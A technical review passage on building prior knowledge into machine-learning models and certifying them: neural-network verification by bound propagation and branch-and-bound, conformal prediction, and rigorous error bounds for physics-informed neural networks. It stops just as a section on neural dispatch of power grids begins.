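# Building physical laws and logical rules into machine-learning models with formal safety guarantees

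## Background: putting knowledge into a model and proving things about it

A machine-learning model maps inputs to outputs, and training fits its adjustable numbers, the weights, to examples. Engineers often know much about the mapping before they collect any examples: that energy balances, how much current a cable can carry, that a traffic light never shows red and green together. This prior knowledge can make a model more accurate or let it train on less data. It can also support a proof, called a certificate, about what the model will do.

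A certificate guarantees that, for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P, provided that assumptions A hold. X is the input domain and P is the specification. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write this guarantee as the inequality h(x) > 0 for all x in the domain, where h turns the model's output into a number that is positive when the property holds. For an image classifier, the domain is often the set of all images that differ from one photograph by at most ε at every pixel, and h is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. If h is positive over the whole set, no change within that limit can alter the predicted label.

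High accuracy does not guarantee that a model obeys known rules. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, illustrate this with the undisputed rule that a patient's chance of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the chance within five. They trained classifiers to predict the risk at different time horizons, using data from participants aged 40 and over in UK Biobank, a British health study of about 500,000 people. For some patients, the predicted risk fell as the horizon lengthened. The classifiers had learned each horizon separately, with nothing in the training to link them.

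### Where a certificate can fail

Engineers verified software and microchips long before they tried to verify neural networks. *Sciduction* (2012) describes the scheme they used. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and reports whether the system has the property in that environment. Some tools also supply the proof when the answer is yes. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) applies the same scheme to systems with a learned component, such as a self-driving car with a vision network, and explains that engineers write down the environment model to make their assumptions explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the environment, the specification and the system as separate challenges. A mistake in any one of them can invalidate a certificate even when the other two are sound.

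Specifications in industry are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, according to *Sciduction*. A detector that never reports a traffic light satisfies the rule against reporting red and green together, so a proof that it follows the rule would be correct but useless to a driver.

The model of the world can be wrong too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. In one task, the verifier must prove that a learned controller keeps a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, stable within a stated region. The team that proposed the task replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network fitted to approximate them, so that verifiers don't have to handle the trigonometric functions in the real equations. A successful proof therefore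 holds for the fitted network. Whether it also holds for the drone depends on the error of the fit, which the certificate does not cover. Many other VNN-COMP tasks need no model of the world because they concern a network's outputs in isolation (open loop). *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) reports on a sister competition about closed-loop behaviour, in which the network's outputs act on a physical system and change its next inputs. Closed-loop results are closer to what an operator wants to know, but they depend on more assumptions.

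A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. Even if a method is proved sound on paper, the program that implements it can have bugs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of image-recognition networks, but these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No rival tool had found a counterexample, so comparing tools did not expose the error. Zhou and colleagues built a test for such bugs. They trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which are inputs within the permitted range that the network misclassifies. One part of the training loss pushed the network to get the planted points wrong by a small margin, and the other trained it to resist attack everywhere else, so that the standard search for counterexamples would fail to find them. Any verifier that reports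 a proof despite a planted counterexample has a bug. The test found bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, Kaulen and colleagues list incorrect or unsupported results from three of the seven tools in the main track of 2025. Most came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose author describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The count rose to five tools when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. They tried this tolerance because floating-point rounding makes the same network give slightly different outputs on different machines. For the same reason, a certificate proved for the mathematical definition of a network can fail when the network runs on a particular chip.

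### Where prior knowledge enters

Combining data with known laws predates the current names for it. Weather forecasters have merged measurements with mechanistic models since the 1950s. In artificial intelligence, systems that reasoned with explicit symbols dominated until the 1980s, and neural networks gained ground in the 1990s. Knowledge-based artificial neural networks (KBANN), from that decade, combined symbolic rules with neural networks. Their builders turned the terms of each logical rule into network units and the dependencies into weighted links, added some spare units, perturbed the weights slightly and then trained the network in the ordinary way. The rules supplied a starting point, but training could move the weights away from them, so the finished network was not guaranteed to obey them.

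von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, gave the field its umbrella term and a taxonomy. Informed machine learning, by their definition, learns from data and from prior knowledge that exists separately from the data and enters the process explicitly. They sort methods by three questions. Where does the knowledge come from (natural science, social science, experts, everyday life)? In what form does it come? They count eight forms, among them algebraic equations, differential equations, logic rules and simulation results. And where does it enter: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, or the check on the finished model? Simulated training examples are a common answer to the last question, and on their own they prove nothing. A certificate needs knowledge in one of the later places.

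The term neuro-symbolic, for systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules or symbolic reasoning, has since widened. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) extends its analysis to physics-informed neural networks, which train on a differential equation as well as on data. It also places systems on a scale of assurance, from lowest to highest: models that need outside validation, models trained with relaxed constraints, models with a mixture, models verified afterwards, and models "verified by design". The scale is useful because two models can be "informed" by the same law and still sit at opposite ends of it.

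#### In the training loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. von Rueden and colleagues write the informed version as a weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ · (error on labelled examples) + λ₂ · (penalty on complexity) + λ₃ · (violation of prior knowledge)

One example is a lake, where deeper water is at least as dense as shallower water. If the model predicts densities ρ₁ and ρ₂ at depths d₁ < d₂, the violation is max(0, ρ₁ − ρ₂), which is zero when the predictions follow the rule. Engineers can compute the violation without measured densities, so they can apply it at depths where nobody has taken a sample.

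A rule added to the loss as a penalty is a soft constraint, meaning the trained model can still violate it. Suppose a quantity can never exceed 1, but a noisy sensor has recorded 1.2. Training minimises (f − 1.2)² + λ · max(0, f − 1)², where f is the prediction and λ is the penalty's weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 1 + 0.2/(1 + λ). The prediction is 1.02 with λ = 9 and 1.002 with λ = 99, and no finite weight brings it down to 1. This is the best case, with a single training point and a perfect optimiser. With more points, the penalty does not directly constrain the model between them. Soft constraints are easy to add to almost any model and often reduce violations, but certifying that the model obeys the rule requires another method.

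#### In the architecture or the output layer

A hard constraint holds for every output because the model's structure, or a final correction step, leaves no way to break it. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, explain a good example, the port-Hamiltonian neural network. It models a physical system through its stored energy H, a matrix J that moves energy around inside the system and a matrix R that dissipates it. With v for the gradient of H, u for the control input and y for the output paired with it, the stored energy changes at the rate

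dH/dt = vᵀJv − vᵀRv + yᵀu,

where yᵀu is the power supplied from outside. Physics requires that J only redistribute energy and that R never create it. Instead of learning J and R directly, the network learns two unrestricted matrices S and L and sets J = S − Sᵀ and R = LLᵀ. Then vᵀJv is always zero, and vᵀRv is the squared length of Lᵀv, which cannot be negative. Stored energy can never rise faster than the supply, whatever weights the training settles on.

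The guarantee covers only that property. Drgoňa and colleagues note that the same structure does not ensure that the system's resting point is stable. It also does not ensure that the learned H is the right energy function, so a badly trained model can satisfy the energy balance exactly for the wrong energy.

Their tutorial also includes a case where a hard constraint can become soft. A linear model x(next) = Kx is stable if every eigenvalue of K has absolute value below 1. Writing K as a product UΣV and using a squashing function to keep the entries of the diagonal matrix Σ below 1 guarantees stability, but only if U and V are orthogonal (they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them). Building U and V from reflections makes them exactly orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the loss for departures from orthogonality only encourages it, so stability is no longer guaranteed. Checking a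 claim that a model is stable by construction therefore means checking how each part of the construction is enforced.

Output layers constrain the model's answer rather than its internal computation. Projection layers move a forbidden output to the nearest permitted one, and logical output layers rule out label combinations that contradict a set of rules. Chiatti and colleagues mention layers that give zero probability to any text outside a prescribed grammar. In each case the rule holds on every input, which is a great attraction of hard constraints. The drawbacks are that engineers must be able to write the rule in a form the layer can enforce quickly, and that the model will follow the rule even when the rule is wrong.

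#### After training, and while the model runs

Verification after training checks whether the specification holds over the input domain, without changing the model. It can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed. If it finds a counterexample, someone has to change the model and verify it again.

A runtime monitor checks a model's outputs one at a time in operation and replaces any that would break a safety condition. For the diabetes scores, if a ten-year risk were lower than the five-year risk, a monitor could raise it to match. This would make the scores consistent but no more accurate. A moving machine is harder to monitor, because an action that is safe now may make a collision unavoidable two seconds later. The monitor has to predict consequences, as control barrier functions do for robots and drones, so it depends on a model of the machine's motion. It also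 needs a safe fallback that is still available when it rejects an action.

### Proving a property of a trained network

Most verifiers concentrate on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard terms: a unit is active if z is positive for every input in the domain, inactive if z is never positive, and unstable if the bounds on z don't establish either. Active and inactive units are linear functions. Unstable units make verification difficult because n of them can switch on and off in up to 2ⁿ combinations.

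Exact methods face the combinations directly. Mixed-integer programming, a general optimisation technique, assigns each unstable unit a variable b that must be 0 or 1, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities pin down the unit's output a:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

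When b = 1, the constraints leave only a = z, and when b = 0, only a = 0. The solver minimises h over the domain, and a positive minimum proves the property. A satisfiability solver instead searches the domain for an input that produces a forbidden output. It returns either "satisfiable" with a counterexample, or "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes how Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, splits a ReLU into its zero part and its pass-through part, choosing which unit to split based on how often its constraint fails in trial solutions. Exact methods always reach an answer eventually, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

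Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It pushes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. Take a network with one input and two units,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x in [0, 2].

When x is between 0 and 1 the second unit gives zero, so y = x. When x is between 1 and 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, gives a wider answer. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting these intervals gives a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 2 − 0, so the bounds are [−1, 2]. They are sound because the true range lies inside them, but they are loose because the calculation ignores that both units share one input. Reaching −1 would require x = 0 in the first unit and x = 2 in the second. A specification such as y ≥ −0.5 is true here, but these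 bounds cannot prove it.

The verifier can split the domain at x = 1. On [0, 1] the second unit is always zero, so y = x and the bounds are [0, 1]. On [1, 2] both units pass their input through, so the verifier can cancel x before inserting any numbers, which gives y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the two halves give [0, 1], the true range. If the verifier did not cancel x, interval arithmetic on [1, 2] would still return [0, 2], and dividing that half into pieces of width w would only narrow the answer to [1 − w, 1 + w].

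Stronger tools use straight lines as bounds instead of constants. On [0, 2], ReLU(x − 1) lies above the line x − 1 and below the line x/2, so y lies between x − x/2 = x/2 and x − (x − 1) = 1. Since x/2 is at least 0, this gives the exact range [0, 1] without splitting. In a network with thousands of unstable units, the gaps between the lines and the true function build up from layer to layer, so splitting becomes necessary again.

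Branch-and-bound organises the splitting. The verifier computes a lower bound on h over the domain. If the bound is above zero, the property holds there. If the verifier finds an input where h is negative, it has a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it splits the problem and treats each part the same way, until it has proved the property on every part or found a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verification methods were special cases of this loop. Tools differ mainly in how they compute bounds and what they split. Splitting the input domain, as above, suits networks with few inputs. For images, which have thousands of inputs, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) says it is far more efficient to split an unstable unit into its two cases.

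By the 2025 competition the best tools had converged on branch-and-bound with straight-line bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. According to the benchmark descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let only a single pixel vary. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the architecture behind many current image models, the proposers made the networks shallow and narrow and replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to verify. The resulting models classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. For another benchmark the same team replaced the main body of an object detector with a much smaller one, so the proofs for both benchmarks hold only for the simplified networks.

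### Guarantees for a stated fraction of cases

When a proof over every input is infeasible, conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee that works with any model of any size. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) present a simple version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose a model forecasts temperature. An engineer sets aside 99 cases not used in training, measures the size of the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90 per cent coverage, she takes the 90th error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 1.8 degrees, every new forecast gets a margin of 1.8 degrees either way.

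If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Of those places, 90 are at or below the chosen error, so the true temperature falls inside the margin with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This holds even for a poor model, but its margins will be wide. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the condition that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities.

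The guarantee holds only on average, so a forecaster with 90 per cent coverage may be right on every calm day and wrong in most storms. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) recounts a proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data. High reliability also requires a lot of data. The formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives an infinite margin whenever the permitted failure rate is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. A finite margin therefore requires at least 999 cases for a failure rate of one in a thousand, and at least 999,999 for one in a million.

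*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) nevertheless recommends the method for autonomous systems because it scales to complex systems and is easy to use. NNV, one of the 2025 competition tools, has added a conformal option for networks too large for its exact analysis. The weak point in these uses is the assumption that future data will resemble the calibration data. A controller that acts on its own predictions can steer a vehicle into situations missing from the calibration set, and an attacker who chooses the inputs breaks exchangeability. A proof over an input domain still holds for any input the attacker chooses within that domain.

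## Neural solvers for differential equations with certified error

A differential equation describes how a quantity changes. In an ordinary differential equation (ODE), the quantity depends on one variable, usually time, and in a partial differential equation (PDE), it depends on several, such as time and position. Few of the equations engineers need have exact solutions they can write down, so computers approximate them, traditionally by calculating values at points on a grid over time and space. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) needs no grid and instead takes a time and a position as inputs and outputs the approximate solution there. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced the method under this name in 2019. PINNs are suited to error certificates because anyone can substitute the network's output into the equation and measure the mismatch without knowing the true solution.

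### Training a PINN

Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid motion, is a standard test. It asks for a function u(t, x), with t from 0 to 1 and x from −1 to 1, that satisfies

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x² = 0.

The solution must also equal −sin(πx) at t = 0 (the initial condition) and zero at x = −1 and x = 1 (the boundary conditions). When a network û takes the place of u, the left-hand side usually differs from zero. Its value at a point is the residual there. Automatic differentiation, the technique that supplies gradients during training, also supplies the derivatives of û. The training loss has a term for each requirement:

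loss = w₁ · (average squared residual at collocation points) + w₂ · (average squared error in the initial condition) + w₃ · (average squared error on the boundary)

The collocation points are sample points inside the domain, and engineers can choose as many as they like. If they have measured data, they add a fourth term for the measurements.

All three terms are soft constraints. Engineers can turn the boundary conditions into hard constraints by multiplying the network's output by 1 − x², which is zero at both ends, but the equation itself normally remains a soft constraint.

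Training can fail in several ways. The function u = 0 satisfies Burgers' equation and its boundary conditions and violates only the initial condition, so a badly weighted loss can pull the network towards this wrong solution. A network can also satisfy the equation at late times while its early values are still wrong, which makes its later values wrong too. "Causal" training schemes counter this by fitting early times first. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) cites several studies in which PINNs failed to reach a reasonable approximation even on toy problems.

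Even a tiny loss proves nothing about the solution between the collocation points. Take the equation u' = −u with u(0) = 1, whose solution is e^(−t), and put a collocation point at every hundredth of a time unit. The function

û(t) = e^(−t) + sin²(100πt)

starts at the right value and has zero residual at every collocation point, because the added term and its slope both vanish there. The loss is exactly zero. Halfway between two points, û is wrong by 1, which is as large as the true solution ever gets.

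Random sampling makes this coincidence unlikely, but it can still miss a narrow spike in the residual. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) examined a published PINN for the diffusion-sorption equation, which models how contaminants spread through groundwater while the surrounding material holds some of them back. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 in 10,000 random samples, but 21.09 in a million.

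### From residual to error

Suppose an engineer does know that the residual r(t) never exceeds 0.01 in size, and that the network starts at exactly the right value. For u' = −u, the network satisfies û' = −û + r. Subtracting the true equation gives an equation for the error E = û − u:

E' = −E + r, with E(0) = 0.

Moving −E to the left and multiplying by e^t turns the left-hand side into the derivative of e^t · E. Integrating from 0 to t then gives

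E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) · r(s) ds, so |E(t)| ≤ 0.01 · (1 − e^(−t)).

At t = 1 the error is at most 0.01 · (1 − 1/e), or about 0.0063, and it can never exceed 0.01. It stays bounded because the equation damps the network's earlier mistakes. The factor e^(−(t−s)) is the fraction of a mistake made at time s that remains at time t.

For u' = +u, the same steps give |E(t)| ≤ 0.01 · (e^t − 1), because this equation amplifies errors. At t = 10 the bound is about 220, and the error can get that large. If u(0) = 0, the true solution stays at zero, while a network with a constant residual of 0.01 reaches about 220.

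An error of 220 would matter less for a solution that starts at 1, because by t = 10 the solution has grown to about 22,000 and the error is at most 1 per cent of it. In the decaying case, the solution has shrunk to 0.000045 by then, so a guaranteed error of at most 0.01 is excellent in absolute terms but useless in relative terms. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends on the stability of the equation and on whether the engineer needs absolute or relative accuracy.

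More generally, if the equation amplifies errors at rate a, the initial error is E₀ and the residual is at most δ, then

|E(t)| ≤ e^(at) · E₀ + δ · (e^(at) − 1)/a.

Better training reduces the initial error E₀ and the residual δ but cannot change a. With a = 1 and no initial error, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 at t = 10 requires a residual below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Finding the growth rate

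*Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) applied this reasoning to PINNs for ODEs. Its bound is a posteriori, meaning that they compute it after training, for a particular network, without the true solution. For an equation x' = f(t, x) with any number of components, the growth rate in the bound is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of change in x.

L is easy to define, but it often makes the error bound too large because it cannot be negative and so does not account for damping. For u' = −u it equals 1, the same as for u' = +u, so the bound at t = 10 is 220, when 0.01 would be correct. For linear systems x' = Ax, Hillebrecht and Unger therefore use two other constants, α and β, chosen so that the system multiplies an initial error by at most β · e^(αt), where α can be negative. On the test equation x' = −2x, with α = −2 and β = 1, their bound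 was only slightly above the true error of a small network.

Whenever A is diagonalisable, they use a shortcut, setting β = 1 and taking α as the largest real part of A's eigenvalues. This is only safe in general if the eigenvectors are perpendicular. For example, the system x' = −x + 100y and y' = −2y has eigenvalues −1 and −2. An initial error of 1 in y produces an error of 25 in x by t = 0.69, but the shortcut gives a bound of only 0.5 on the total error at that time.

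Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, use a constant that avoids this problem. Their one-sided constant μ measures how fast two nearby solutions can move apart:

(f(u) − f(v)) · (u − v) ≤ μ · ‖u − v‖² for all states u and v in a given region.

For a linear system, μ is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. It can be negative, and the bound is valid without the extra factor β. The bound can still be very loose, as in the system with x and y above, where μ is about 48.5. It works best for systems that rotate, because rotation increases L but carries two solutions around together without separating them. Huseynov and colleagues tested a state that spirals outwards and found a true error of 0.039 at the final time. The one-sided bound was 0.060, while the bound based on L was about 23.

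They also derive lower bounds on the error, which can prove that a network is not accurate enough. In the spiral test, the lower bound was 0.033, and the upper and lower bounds closely enclosed the true error. The basic lower bound follows the initial error forward in time, so it is zero when the network satisfies the initial condition exactly. For linear systems, they provide a substitute that uses the direction of the residual as well as its size.

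The largest example has 96 linear equations, with decay rates from 1 to 10,000. The true error at the end was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and the upper bound was 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than 5,000 times larger but still small. By contrast, the Lipschitz bound contains the factor e^10,000. The certificate can handle 96 dimensions because it follows the trajectory from just one starting state. A certificate for every starting state in a 96-dimensional box would be much harder to obtain.

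Nonlinear equations add a difficulty because the growth rate varies from state to state. Hillebrecht and Unger estimate L by computing it at the collocation points and taking the largest value. They warn that with too few points the estimate can be too low, which would invalidate the bound. Huseynov and colleagues prove their constants on a chosen region, and the certificate holds only while both the network's trajectory and the true one stay inside it. The true trajectory is unknown, so a separate proof must show that it stays inside.

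Hillebrecht and Unger's nonlinear test was a pendulum on a moving cart. They split four seconds of motion into 50 short intervals, each with a new starting state. Their bound always stayed above the error, which they measured against a finely stepped numerical solution. Most of the bound came from the network's error at the start of each interval. For systems with a large L, they suggest measuring the real state from time to time and restarting the bound from there, before the exponential factor dominates.

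### Partial differential equations

A second paper from the same year, *Certified machine learning: Rigorous a posteriori error bounds for PDE defined PINNs* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022), extends the method to linear PDEs. The bound becomes

M · e^(ωt) · (initial error) + ∫₀ᵗ M · e^(ω(t−s)) · (residual at time s) ds + (effect of boundary errors),

where M and ω play the parts of β and α. Each error here is a total over the whole spatial domain (the square root of the integrated squared error), so the certificate does not limit the error at any single position. The boundary term disappears if the network satisfies the boundary conditions exactly. Otherwise it requires another constant, which describes how strongly an error at the edge affects the interior.

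For simple equations, mathematicians already know these constants. In a test with heat flowing along a rod, Hillebrecht and Unger first used only the fact that heat flow never amplifies errors (ω = 0), and then the known decay rate (ω = −π²/5). Using the decay rate made the bound 2.25 times tighter at the end of the test. In a test where a shape drifts across a plane, they trained the network up to t = 4, and the bound still held at t = 8, as expected, because it uses the residual at those later times even though the training didn't cover them.

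The method worked less well on harder equations. For the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, the researchers tested a decaying vortex pattern with a known solution. Their network conserved the fluid's volume only approximately, which the theory does not allow for, so they state that the bound is no longer rigorous. The bound was also about 100 times larger than the true error. For the Klein-Gordon equation, a wave equation from quantum physics, they estimated M by simulating random inputs and recording how much each one grew. This showed that M is at least 164, but a certificate needs an upper limit on M, which simulating examples cannot provide.

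Hillebrecht and Unger (2025), in *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, compute constants for complicated shapes without solving the PDE itself. They approximate the PDE on a finite-element mesh, which divides the domain into small cells, compute the constants from the resulting matrices, and refine the mesh until the values settle. For the heated rod, they prove that the computed decay rate converges to the exact one. For slow, viscous flow around a cylinder in two dimensions, they estimate the limits from the computed values and obtain a growth rate of about 0.014. They report that the bound stayed above the network's error. By their own distinction, however, a calculation with estimated limits gives an error indicator, which is less rigorous than a certificate.

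In the same paper, when Hillebrecht and Unger left the boundary terms out of the heat calculation, the result fell well below the network's actual error. Their new bound also depends on how fast the boundary error changes over time, so they added that rate to the training loss.

Two papers from the summer of 2026 give error certificates for other kinds of network. *CS-PIKAN* (2026) uses Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions as well as their weights. All 27 of its certificates held when compared with the true errors. In three drift problems, the true errors were 0.4, 1.1 and 3.1 per cent of the solution, and the certified bounds were 2.4, 5.5 and 15.8 per cent. The bounds are loose partly because they are calculated from the full size of the residual everywhere, even though the effects of a residual that oscillates rapidly between positive and negative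 largely cancel.

*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network that outputs the coefficients of a piecewise linear function on a mesh. The certificate compares this function with the solution of the discretised equations, and a separate term accounts for the error from discretising the original PDE. The mesh reduces the comparison to a problem in linear algebra, but the method loses PINNs' distinctive advantage of not needing a mesh.

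By the standards of engineering simulation, flow past one cylinder in two dimensions is a small problem.

### Bounding the residual over the whole domain

All the error bounds above need an upper limit on the residual at every moment. Hillebrecht and Unger compute the residual at n evenly spaced times and add an allowance for the times in between. The allowance is K · t³/(12n²) multiplied by the growth factor, where K is an upper limit on the size of the integrand's second derivative. The allowance is guaranteed to be large enough only if K is correct, and if K were estimated from samples that missed a spike, it would be too small. Huseynov and colleagues call a certificate only "conditionally rigorous" when such quantities come from samples.

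Eiras and colleagues instead prove a limit on the residual over the continuous domain. Their method, ∂-CROWN, extends CROWN, a form of bound propagation with straight lines. The difficulty is that the residual contains derivatives of the network. For a network with one input and one hidden layer,

û(x) = Σ wₖ · tanh(aₖx + bₖ) and û'(x) = Σ wₖ · aₖ · tanh'(aₖx + bₖ).

The derivative is another network built from the same weights, with tanh' in place of tanh. Since tanh' lies between 0 and 1, bound propagation can handle it as usual. The second derivative uses tanh'' in the same way, and in deeper networks the chain rule adds more products at each layer.

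Products of unknown quantities, such as u · ∂u/∂x in Burgers' equation, need one more step. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

p · q ≥ p₀ · q + q₀ · p − p₀ · q₀,

a lower bound without any product of unknowns. Similar inequalities give upper bounds.

These bounds are too loose to be useful over the whole domain, so ∂-CROWN splits the domain into pieces. At each step it divides the piece whose certified bound is furthest from the largest or smallest value found by sampling. Eiras and colleagues tested four published problems, each with one space dimension: Burgers' equation, Schrödinger's equation from quantum mechanics, the Allen-Cahn equation for the separation of metals in an alloy, and the diffusion-sorption equation. They used two million splits for each equation's residual.

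| Equation | Hidden layers × units | Largest squared residual in 10⁴ samples | Largest in 10⁶ samples | Certified upper limit | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen-Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

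The true maximum residual lies between the largest sampled value and the certified limit. These differ by only about 1 per cent for the last two equations, but for Burgers and Schrödinger the limit is six to seven times the sampled value. The residual can be large even when the limit is tight. For the diffusion-sorption network, the maximum was about 19,000 times what the 10,000-sample test had found. Residuals of different equations are not comparable, so the large Allen-Cahn value does not by itself mean that network is worse.

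The run times are for a laptop processor. Training the first three networks took between 13 and 24 minutes each, so certifying their residuals took hundreds of times longer. Certifying each initial or boundary condition took 40 minutes or less. Splitting takes most of the time. After 10,000 seconds on Burgers' equation, ∂-CROWN had reduced the certified limit to 13, compared with 178 for a rival method with more thorough propagation and 2,780 for interval arithmetic. All three figures were far above the largest sampled value of 0.018.

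Larger problems would make this worse. Halving a piece along each of its inputs produces four pieces with one space dimension plus time, and sixteen with three space dimensions plus time. Equations with higher derivatives lengthen the chain of calculations and loosen the bounds. Eiras and colleagues had hoped to try Navier-Stokes networks from earlier papers, but neither the trained models nor the training code was public.

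∂-CROWN certifies the residual, and Eiras and colleagues say that it gives no formal guarantee about the error in the solution. When they compared Burgers networks from different stages of training, those with larger residuals also tended to have larger errors, but this correlation does not bound the error. Turning the certified residual into a certified error would require a growth rate for Burgers' equation. Even if the equation did not amplify errors, a squared residual of 0.103 (a residual of 0.32) would allow an error of 0.32 by t = 1, for a solution that stays between −1 and 1. Eiras and colleagues measured an average error of about 0.0006.

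### Are learned solvers faster?

The usual argument for a learned solver is speed. Eiras and colleagues cite a classical solver that takes about 60 seconds to solve the diffusion-sorption equation and a PINN that takes 0.0027 seconds, more than 10,000 times faster. But this PINN is the network with the hidden spike in its residual, and certifying it took as long as about 40,000 runs of the classical solver.

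Comparisons like this one are often unfair, according to McGreivy and Hakim. They reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve PDEs from fluid mechanics and related fields and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They argue that a fair comparison requires the two methods to have equal accuracy or equal run time, because a standard solver also becomes much faster on a coarser grid. The standard method must also be an efficient one for the equation. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79 per cent) failed to meet at least one condition. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

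McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons in ten papers with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. They also found signs that researchers rarely publish negative results. Only four of the 82 papers in the review reported that machine learning did worse.

Defenders of learned solvers can reply that the learned solver was not beaten in three of the ten repeated comparisons, and that 14 of the 76 papers passed both tests. The repeated comparisons mostly covered one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, so they are weaker evidence about complicated geometries. The ratings also depend on the two reviewers' judgement of what counts as an efficient method, although the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

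McGreivy and Hakim excluded PINNs from the 79 per cent figure because they considered it already well known that standard methods outperform PINNs at solving an equation whose conditions are fully specified. They describe PINNs as orders of magnitude slower at this task when training time is included. PINNs have had some success at inverse problems, such as inferring an unknown coefficient from measurements, but to McGreivy and Hakim they do not appear to outperform grid-based methods there.

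A PINN is easier to justify when one trained network can solve many cases. Hillebrecht and Unger's pendulum network takes the starting state and the cart's acceleration as inputs, so a controller could call it repeatedly without retraining. Each solution needs its own error bound, which requires evaluating the residual at many time points (about 250 in their simplest example). To avoid this computation, they trained a second network to predict the bound. They penalised underestimates up to 1,000 times more heavily than overestimates, but the predicted bound is still an estimate, so the true error is no longer guaranteed to stay within it.

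Hillebrecht and Unger acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the practical benefits of neural networks over classical methods "have yet to be shown or are even challenged". They see one attraction in problems with many dimensions, where the number of grid points becomes unmanageable. But certifying the residual by splitting the domain has the same problem, because the number of subdomains also becomes unmanageable as dimensions are added.

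## Neural networks that dispatch a power grid within its limits

Grid operators adjust power stations throughout the day so that generation matches demand at the lowest cost without overloading any equipment. The calculation behind this, called optimal power flow, takes the demand at every bus (a point where lines, generators or consumers connect) and returns a setting for every generator. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the calculation in milliseconds. For PINNs, the aim was to bound the error in the solution. A dispatch with a small error can still overload a line, so a certificate for a grid has to bound how far the neural network's dispatch can exceed each limit.

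### Optimal power flow

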